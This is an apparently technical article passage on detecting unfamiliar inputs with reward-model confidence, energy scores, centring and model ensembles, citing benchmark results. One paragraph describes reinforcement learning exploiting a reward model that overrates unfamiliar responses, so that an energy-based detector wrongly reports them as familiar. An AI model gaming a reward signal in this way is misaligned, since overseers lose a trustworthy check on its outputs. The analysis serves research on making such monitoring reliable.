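Two equally good answers to a familiar prompt should get nearly equal rewards. The margin is then close to 0 and the confidence close to its minimum of 0.5, so a detector that flags low confidence will flag the pair as OOD. Such ties are common. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of four responses to each prompt from 0 to 4. For 57 of the prompts, all four responses had the same rating. Two samples from one language model are also often alike, so reinforcement learning probably produces many pairs with small margins on familiar prompts.

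A small margin is therefore a sign of label uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, similarly separates methods that use the margin, which estimate uncertainty about the preference, from methods that estimate uncertainty about the rewards themselves. Two rewards of 2 have a margin of 0 no matter how well the training data determine them. A reward of 5 against a reward of 1 gives a confidence of 0.98, even if both numbers are little better than guesses. Estimating how well the data determine a reward requires more than the margin, usually several models.

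### What energy adds to the margin

Rewards of 2 and 1 have the same margin as rewards of −4 and −5, so both pairs have a confidence of 0.73. Their energies are about −2.3 and 3.7. An operator with an energy threshold of 0 would accept the first pair and flag the second.

The difference comes entirely from the average reward of each pair. Writing $\bar r = (r_A + r_B)/2$ and $m = r_A - r_B$, one can split the energy into two parts:

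$$E = -\bar r - \log\left(e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2}\right)$$

The second part depends only on the margin, so it contains nothing that the confidence does not. Any further information in the energy comes from $\bar r$, and preference training does not fix $\bar r$. The usual loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)$$

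Adding any amount $c(x)$ to both rewards changes the energy by $-c(x)$ but leaves this loss unchanged, just as a common offset leaves a classifier's loss unchanged. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, subtracting 6 from both rewards turns the pair (2, 1) into (−4, −5), and the loss stays the same whichever response is preferred.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with two prompts. The preferred and rejected responses have rewards of 101 and 100 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. The model ranks both pairs correctly. But the rejected response to the first prompt has a far higher reward than the preferred response to the second, so the rewards are useless for comparing responses across prompts. An energy detector makes this kind of comparison when it applies one threshold to all prompts. The energies for these two prompts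 are about −101.3 and −1.3.

A free offset need not be a random one, since training may still push it in a particular direction. For classifiers, gradient descent tends to give training inputs a high top logit. Whether something similar happens in a reward model depends on how a training step on one pair affects the reward of another response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked this out for the simplified case in which training changes only the last layer. If $h$ is the feature vector of a prompt and response, the change in the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ is proportional to

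$$\left\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)\right\rangle$$

LeVine and colleagues justify the energy score by noting that a classifier's logit for a class rises as an input comes to resemble the training examples of that class. For a reward model, this holds only for the responses that people preferred. Resembling the rejected responses, which are also part of the training data, lowers the reward. The reward therefore rises if a new response has features more like those of the preferred response than those of the rejected one. If it resembles both equally, its reward stays the same, however familiar it is.

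This suggests that energy mostly measures quality. The negative energy of a pair exceeds the higher of the two rewards by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.7, so an energy threshold flags roughly those pairs in which both responses score badly, even if the prompt is ordinary. In the summary experiments, scrambling a summary also makes it worse, and a French summary is worse for most readers of an English post. The energy score may therefore have detected many of the altered pairs because the summaries were poor and rightly received low rewards, rather than because they were out of distribution. Comparing the altered pairs with equally poor summaries in ordinary English would have helped to separate these explanations, but LeVine and colleagues did not do this.

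The results of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fit this interpretation. They pooled the responses to all 378 HelpSteer prompts, kept the 30% with the highest rewards, and looked up their human ratings. The six reward models in their main analysis selected responses with a mean rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Then, for each prompt, they had two language models write twelve more responses and subtracted the mean reward of these from the rewards of the original four. This removes most of the prompt's offset without changing the ranking within each prompt. The mean rating of the selected responses fell for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

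Three of the six had trained only on pairwise preferences, which do not determine the offset of the rewards. These lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, and the last lost at least two thirds of its advantage over random selection. So the level of the rewards carried information even where the training loss did not require it to. However, that information was about how good the responses to a prompt were, while a detector needs a measure of how familiar they are.

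Reinforcement learning makes this confusion dangerous. If the learning agent finds an unfamiliar kind of response that the reward model overrates, the high reward gives the pair a low energy, so the energy detector classifies it as familiar. In the Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduced, the energy would have fallen, incorrectly indicating more familiar inputs, while the game score collapsed.

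### Centring

Some developers add a term to the loss that discourages large offsets. A common version penalises the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair:

$$\ell_{\text{centred}} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \gamma\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

$\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is smallest when the two rewards sum to zero. In the example from Xu and colleagues, perfect centring turns both (101, 100) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). Centring preserves the ranking within each pair and makes rewards for different prompts comparable, which Xu and colleagues need because they train on single, unpaired responses. *RewardUQ* instead includes the term because reward models that each have their own arbitrary offset will give different rewards even when they agree on every preference.

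*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default training.

For OOD detection, centring has an awkward side effect. If it worked perfectly, $\bar r$ would be 0 for every pair and the energy would be

$$E = -\log\left(e^{m/2} + e^{-m/2}\right)$$

This depends only on the size of the margin, so energy and confidence would rank all pairs identically. Centring removes the arbitrary part of the energy score, along with the only part that distinguished it from confidence. In practice the penalty is weak and acts only on training pairs, so an unfamiliar pair could still have a mean reward far from zero. But the penalty doesn't determine whether that mean will be too high or too low, and an energy threshold flags only pairs whose mean is too low. An operator who wants to use energy should at least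 find out whether the reward model's developers centred its rewards.

### Prompt shift and response shift

A classifier has one input, but a reward model has a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt shift as a change in the distribution of prompts, for example when a developer trains a reward model in one domain and uses it in another. Under response shift, the distribution of prompts stays the same but the distribution of responses changes. This happens when another language model writes the responses, or when the original language model changes through training, as in reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts.

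*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) suggests how unreliable a reward model can become under response shift. It uses a language model's next-token probabilities to decide whether the preference data support a response. On pairs of unsupported responses, the reward model agreed with a stronger reference model only 58.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

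The effect of a shift also depends on how the reward model computes its rewards. An explicit reward model adds an output layer to a language model and reads the reward from that layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and trains a language model on the preference pairs directly. The trained language model then implies a reward for each response,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

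where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The margin of two such rewards gives a confidence in the usual way.

Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out data from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the comparisons on the familiar data, but in over 90% on the unfamiliar data. Under shift, the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The explicit models also did better when only the prompts shifted, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the responses did, with new ones from versions of Llama 3.

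Razin and colleagues later found that this ranking can reverse. They trained both kinds of reward model on either general chat or mathematics, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, "reworded" covers responses that put familiar content in a different form, including translations, and "new domain" covers subjects absent from the training data. The last two columns give the mean absolute reward margin divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

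| Training data | Test data | Explicit, accuracy | Implicit, accuracy | Explicit, margin | Implicit, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Chat | Reworded | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
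| Mathematics | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The chat-trained implicit models beat the explicit ones by ten points on maths and code. Rewording hurt the implicit models trained on mathematics far more than the explicit ones. Razin and colleagues explain that an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens (words or pieces of words), so raising the reward of one sentence can lower the reward of another with the same meaning. In a simpler experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. On reworded versions of these responses, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, much worse than guessing.

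The margins in the table are a useful check on the older result about confidence. When Razin and colleagues reworded the chat responses, the explicit models lost almost 9 points of accuracy, but their average margin shrank by only 4%. That resembles the overconfidence on lightly changed summaries. For the explicit models trained on mathematics, a new domain reduced accuracy to chance and cut the margin by about half, which is a clearer warning but still far from a margin of zero. And the chat-trained implicit models had smaller margins in the new domain although they were more accurate there. (Because Razin and colleagues rescaled the margins separately for each model and dataset, one can't convert them into confidences, and a shift that shrank all rewards equally would not show up.)

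### Newer reward models

The DeBERTa model's 72% accuracy on familiar summaries doesn't reflect what reward models can do now, but higher benchmark accuracy has not made them robust. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test on which leading reward models exceed 95% accuracy, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some alterations were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were deliberately misleading. The table shows the accuracy of a reward model they trained in the standard way.

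| Category | Original | Altered | Loss from paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

One alteration swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the correct response always puts the final answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues made this swap, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Its large margins on the original problems evidently came partly from the familiar format, so they gave little assurance that the model could check the mathematics.

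Wu and colleagues reduced the damage by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar rewards. The average drop in accuracy on altered chat pairs fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, although accuracy on the original pairs also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. The training used only paraphrases but helped with other alterations too.

Calibration looks better in newer work than it did in 2023. *RewardUQ* trained several kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, a set of chat preferences, and tested them on RewardBench, which has different prompts and responses. For the two model sizes it examined closely, ECE stayed below 10%, compared with the 14.5% that LeVine and colleagues measured on familiar data. The smaller models gave many probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 0.5. The ECE figures are only loosely comparable, because *RewardUQ* chose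 its training settings partly for good calibration.

Calibration can also survive some reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaced the reward model with a judge, a language model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and used this probability as the reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The training questions had known answers, so the reward could be compared with the true accuracy at every step. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the language model did not learn to inflate it. This is encouraging evidence on response shift, though it comes from a short run on questions with checkable answers. The judge also avoids the free offset because, unlike a reward learned from preferences, a probability of being correct has a fixed meaning for each response.

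*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) instead gives the reward model a second output, which labels the input as ID or OOD, and trains that output on synthetic examples of OOD text. Because familiarity is no longer inferred from the reward, a poor answer to a familiar prompt can get a low reward and still count as ID. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what kinds of unfamiliar text to generate.

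## Does disagreement between models reveal more than one model's confidence?

A confidence of 0.5 from one classifier or reward model doesn't show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, but comparing several models trained for the same task sometimes does. If they all give 50/50, the input itself is probably ambiguous. If they give confident but conflicting answers, the training data didn't settle the answer for that input, which is a better reason to suspect that the input is unfamiliar.

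### Splitting the entropy

Suppose $M$ models give an input the class probabilities $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$, with average $\bar p$, and let $H$ denote entropy. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(i)}\bigr) + I$$

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the individual models and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is never negative, and it is zero when all the models give the same probabilities. It measures how much we would expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the true label.

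The table applies this to two cat-dog classifiers. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" in percent. The entropies are in nats, which means they are calculated with natural logarithms.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
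| 90/10 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction can't distinguish the inputs in the first two rows, because it is 50/50 for both, with an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69. In the first row, each model also has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. In the second row, each model is certain, so the expected entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69, which means all the uncertainty is epistemic.

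In the last row, both models are certain that the photograph shows a cat, so every measure of uncertainty is zero, even if the photograph actually shows an airplane. Disagreement can only reveal mistakes that the models don't share.

Variance splits in the same way. A two-class label with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. The average probability is 0.5 in each of the first two rows, so the total variance is 0.25 in both. All of it comes from the variance within the individual models in the first row, and from the variance between their probabilities in the second. Both splits also apply to the preference probabilities of an ensemble of reward models.

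### Getting a reward and an uncertainty

Developers want a reward model's uncertainty mainly so they can penalise uncertain rewards or choose which comparisons people should label. Several methods produce a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for one prompt and response.

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ complete models trained separately. They start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, and sometimes each trains on a different random sample of the data, a technique called bagging. The operator runs every model on the input and takes the mean and standard deviation of their rewards:

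$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_i (r_i - r)^2}$$

If the three members of an ensemble give rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the ensemble's reward is 2 and its uncertainty is 1. Ensembles of image classifiers or guard models work the same way, with class probabilities instead of rewards. The drawback is that ensembles take longer to train. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report that a single ImageNet classifier took about 3 hours to train and ensemble methods took about 25 hours.

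With large language models, developers usually share most of the network between ensemble members. *RewardUQ* tests two such designs. In the first, one frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a feature vector $z$, and 20 small networks, called heads, each compute a reward from $z$. All the heads receive the same features, so the loss can include a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting weights, to stop the heads from becoming too similar. The second design uses eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify the layers of the language model while the original weights stay fixed. Each adapter produces its own features, and a linear head turns them into a reward. In both designs, the mean and standard deviation are computed as before.

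Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random set of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the network several times on the same input, with different units off each time. The spread of the results is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applies this to a language model trained with DPO. It samples 20 dropout patterns just before the output layer, computes the implied reward under each, and takes the mean and standard deviation.

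A Laplace approximation on the last layer needs no repeated runs. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the features, $r = \theta^\top z$. After training, one measures how sharply the loss rises as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. In directions where the loss rises sharply, the data determine $\theta$ well. In flat directions, many values fit almost equally well. The approximation describes the plausible values of $\theta$ by a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained value, with inverse covariance

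$$H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} w\,(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, $I$ is now the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The factor $w$ gives more weight to pairs with small margins, though *RewardUQ* drops it to save computation. The uncertainty of a reward is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

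Suppose there are two features and $H$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. An input with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, because the training pairs differed a lot in the first feature and hardly at all in the second.

This resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but $H$ is computed only from differences between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the second feature marks prompts about cooking. Both responses in a pair share it, so it cancels out, and recipes get a high uncertainty even if half of the training prompts were about cooking. The rewards have a free offset for the same reason, since comparisons don't determine anything that both responses share. Replacing $z$ with $z_A - z_B$ gives the uncertainty of the margin, where shared features cancel.

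To judge a pair of responses from $r$ and $u$, *RewardUQ* draws an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$ around each reward, with $\beta$ equal to 2 for the head ensemble. It counts a preference as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.4 have intervals from 1.4 to 2.6 and from 0.2 to 1.8, which overlap, so the preference is not confident. The largest plausible margin is 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4 and the smallest is 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.4, so the probability that the first response is better lies between 0.40 and 0.92.

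These intervals can be far too wide. If one member gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4 and another gives them 1 and 0, both members put the preference probability at 0.73. Yet each response's reward has a standard deviation of 2.8 across the two members, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Centring the rewards should prevent this, but the best settings found in *RewardUQ* for the head ensemble had a centring penalty of zero on three of ten base models.

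### The hope that models disagree where data are sparse

None of this yet makes disagreement an OOD score. For that, the models must disagree more on inputs unlike the training data. There is an intuitive case for it: all the members had to fit the training data, which forces them to agree there, and nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. (Nothing forces them to disagree elsewhere either.)

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the hope as a formula. They cite a result for some regression models and neural networks in which epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs:

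$$\sigma_{\text{epis}}(x) \propto \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

If uncertainty were exactly inversely proportional to density, an input from a region with a tenth of the density would have ten times the uncertainty, and a threshold on uncertainty would be equivalent to a threshold on density.

One experiment tested the idea on an agent that learned to cross a grid of 12 by 4 cells. In training, the agent started in the left half and had to get past a wall to reach a target in the right half. The OOD test swapped the two sides. The agent's network estimated the future reward of each action, and the uncertainty of that estimate was the OOD score. One version of the network had ten heads on shared hidden layers, and each head received each training example with a probability of 0.2. Other versions used Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs per input.

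The ten heads' uncertainty on the familiar layout fell during training, as epistemic uncertainty should when data accumulate, and stayed lower than on the swapped layout throughout the 10,000 episodes. Adding a fixed, untrained random network to the heads widened the gap between the two layouts. Dropout was much less reliable. Its uncertainty on the familiar layout sometimes rose during training, and at some stages was higher than on the swapped layout. Letting the network learn its own dropout rates didn't fix this.

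The heads' success is modest evidence. The environment was tiny, and the curves show mean uncertainty per episode, averaged over 30 runs, so they are little guide to how well one could flag a single state. The network also learned from scratch, whereas a reward model for language usually starts from a pre-trained language model.

### Reward models with a common ancestor

The most direct test suggests that this difference matters. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles from a single pre-trained language model. For each member, they copied the model, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For bagging, they randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so each member trained on about half of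 the data. Their main model had 417 million parameters.

The average predictions were well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. This also held on summaries of news articles, which served as OOD data. But the news articles were a mild test, because the main model agreed with human choices almost as often on them (61.4%) as on Reddit posts (61.8%).

Gleave and Irving then used the ensemble for active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of picking:

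- the comparison with a preference probability closest to 0.5;
- the comparison with the largest variance between the members' probabilities;
- the one with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member.

None of the rules did significantly better than picking at random. The first rule probably suffers from aleatoric uncertainty. Two equally good summaries have a probability near 0.5, and the human choice between them teaches the model little. The variance rule should avoid that problem, and Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a similar rule helped in most of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

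Active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimates are good, because no rule can beat random choice if all the comparisons are about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right probabilities. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and sampled new labels from them. They then trained ensembles on part of this artificial data and measured the error on each comparison as the divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the true ones. If disagreement predicted error well, the comparisons with the most variance between ensemble members would also have the largest errors.

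The rank correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, where disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Larger models did somewhat better, and bagging made no significant difference.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from one pre-trained model. A simple way to see why this would hurt is to write the reward of member $i$ as

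$$r_i(x) = r^*(x) + b(x) + e_i(x)$$

where $r^*$ is the correct reward, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. The standard deviation between members depends only on the $e_i$. If every member overrates long summaries by about 2 points and the members differ by 0.1, the ensemble looks very certain and is wrong by 2. Pre-training supplies much of what the members know about language, so it is a plausible source of shared errors.

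Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough. That seems optimistic if their explanation is right, because adding members makes the estimate of the spread of the $e_i$ more precise but gives no information about $b$. They also suggest pre-training several smaller language models separately, which addresses the shared error directly. But fine-tuning these models would probably need more human labels than fine-tuning one large pre-trained model. They did not train such an ensemble, so their explanation remains a conjecture. They also tested only one task, the comparison of summaries.

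### Four methods on newer language models

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) covers more methods and much larger models. It compares the head ensemble, the adapter ensemble, dropout with DPO and the Laplace approximation. The base models are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that the Skywork project had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and dropout were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because they require more compute. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with 62,000 comparisons, and two others with 77,000 and 273,000. The test set was always RewardBench.

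Its main score rewards confident preferences that are correct and penalises confident ones that are wrong. Write $a$ for the accuracy, $C_T$ for the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and correct, and $C_F$ for the share on which it is confident and wrong. The score is

$$S = \frac{C_T}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

If a model is 80% accurate and is confident in half of its correct preferences and a fifth of its wrong ones, then $C_T = 0.40$ and $C_F = 0.04$, so its score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37.

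The Laplace approximation scored best in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The base model mattered more than the method. The head ensemble and the Laplace approximation, which both use frozen features, did much better when starting from a Skywork reward model. With an ordinary Qwen3 model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can change the features during training.

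This doesn't quite fit Gleave and Irving's explanation. Heads on frozen features have even more in common than their fully fine-tuned ensemble members did, but they did well when the shared features were good. This is probably because the score depends heavily on accuracy. A base model already trained on 26 million preference pairs gets more comparisons right, so there are fewer errors to detect from its uncertainty.

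Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, they were confidently right more often, without a matching fall in confident errors. The calibration error of the probability bounds also rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. That error is otherwise low, usually below 0.04, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the error counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside the bounds. Bounds that always ran from 0 to 1 would have no error.

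*RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration on RewardBench, but it doesn't test whether the uncertainty is higher there than on familiar comparisons. A method could get the best score even if its uncertainty were the same on both, so these results don't show that the uncertainty detects OOD inputs.

### Disagreement as an OOD score

The more direct evidence comes from image classifiers. Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods on OOD detection and selective prediction. They used each method's epistemic uncertainty as the score for OOD detection and mostly used total uncertainty for selective prediction. For selective prediction, they discarded the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all discard rates. They used ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and smaller ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10.

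| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single model, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
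| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |

The OOD columns give AUROCs. Deep ensembles beat the single model in every column, but their gain on near-OOD images for ImageNet was only 0.006, and temperature scaling a single model did slightly better than the ensemble there. On far-OOD images, temperature scaling a single model achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain. Dropout improved detection little or not at all on ImageNet and made it worse on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on far-OOD images for ImageNet but did worse than the single model on both CIFAR-10 tests.

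The way disagreement is measured also matters. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It records the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class, and considers every probability distribution within those ranges. Its epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among these distributions. For the two cat-dog classifiers that contradict each other, the probability of "cat" ranges from 0 to 1 and the entropy from 0 to 0.69, so the gap is the same as the mutual information. With a thousand classes and ten networks, the two measures can differ, and the wrapper did better in all four OOD columns.

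Evidential models did badly. They try to get epistemic uncertainty from a single run of a single network by having it output an amount of evidence for each class. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs a number $\alpha_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. The predicted probabilities are proportional to these numbers, and the epistemic uncertainty is

$$\frac{K}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

A cat-dog classifier that outputs (1, 1) predicts 50/50 with an uncertainty of 1, and one that outputs (50, 50) makes the same prediction with an uncertainty of 0.02. In theory, this is the distinction we want. A posterior network computes the evidence from the density of the training data in its feature space, so an unfamiliar input should get almost none. On ImageNet, it was barely better than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs. A later version, the natural posterior network, had AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220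 on CIFAR-10, so it usually gave unfamiliar images less uncertainty than familiar ones. Hofman and colleagues take these results as support for earlier criticism that evidential models don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

The benchmark also tested a sub-ensemble, which saves computation by sharing most of one network and training several copies of only its last layers. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly better than the single model at selective prediction, but its disagreement detected OOD inputs no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.502 for near OOD and 0.498 for far OOD. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about members that share too much, although the heads in the grid experiment also shared their hidden layers and still distinguished the two layouts.

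Even a good ensemble of ten networks may not be the best use of the computing it requires. In the bounding-box study, SCALE reached 0.965 on far-OOD images with a single ResNet-50. However, that study used different networks and test sets from the ensemble study, and plain MSP also scored higher in it.

Hofman and colleagues also repeated the active learning test outside language. On a synthetic dataset with five classes, they measured mean accuracy over the course of labelling. A single model with randomly chosen examples reached 0.875. A deep ensemble reached 0.857 when it chose examples by total uncertainty and only 0.783 when it chose by epistemic uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843, compared with 0.794 for the single model with randomly chosen examples, but they attribute most of this gain to the ensemble being a better classifier regardless of which examples it trains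 on.

### Averaging or disagreement?

An ensemble can therefore help because its average prediction is better, even if the disagreement between its members adds little. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, provide a way to compare the average prediction with the disagreement. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over each weight, starting from a prior distribution chosen before training. Raina and Schmah sampled 500 sets of weights from each trained network, which act somewhat like an ensemble of 500 members, and computed both the predictive entropy and the mutual information. Their baseline was the softmax entropy of an ordinary network with the same architecture.

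The table gives AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets. The handwritten digits are from MNIST.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Ordinary entropy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 digits | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 digits | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
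| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 88.0% | 0.905 | 0.912 | 0.687 |

The Bayesian network was a much better detector on digits. Its higher accuracy may explain part of the advantage with 500 or 1,000 images, but with 5,000 images the accuracies were close and the advantage was still large. Mutual information was about as good as predictive entropy, so removing the aleatoric part made little difference.

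On CIFAR-10 the advantage nearly disappeared, and mutual information performed badly. Its AUROC for detecting photographs of textures was 0.564, compared with 0.969 for predictive entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight, whereas the digit networks used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. But the CIFAR-10 prior was also centred on weights from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. If that kept the 500 sampled networks close together, they would have shared most of their errors, like reward models fine-tuned from the same language model. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the dataset, the architecture and the prior all changed together.

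The best average result on CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 0.926, came from a score that ignores disagreement. It averages each class's logit over the 500 samples and takes the largest average. The largest logit from an ordinary fine-tuned network had an AUROC of 0.907.

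## Why are models confident on unfamiliar inputs and unsure on familiar ones?

Most of the scores described so far come from models trained only on ID data. Their training loss depends on which known label, or which of two responses, is right, and doesn't involve OOD inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this makes errors in OOD detection unavoidable. A detector that uses label uncertainty to judge whether an input is OOD will flag ID inputs whose label is unclear and accept OOD inputs that resemble a known class. They consider the whole approach misspecified and don't expect better scores, better training methods or larger models to fix it. Their evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others.

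### Unsure on familiar inputs

Many ImageNet photographs show several of the thousand classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it, but ImageNet gives each only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the photographs with more than one valid label. Classifiers were much less certain about these than about other ID photographs. The AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD images, which show new classes, was only about 0.6.

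A more accurate classifier would not remove this problem. Suppose a cat-dog classifier outputs exactly the right probabilities, and 6% of ID photographs show a cat and a dog together, so both labels are equally good. The classifier gives these photographs a confidence of 0.5. To accept 95% of ID photographs, the operator must set the threshold at 0.5 or lower. But confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two classes, so the detector never flags anything.

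The energy score should be less affected by photographs with several labels, because a photograph that strongly matches two classes can still have high logits. In practice, Li and colleagues found that uncertainty was higher on such photographs under a variety of scores.

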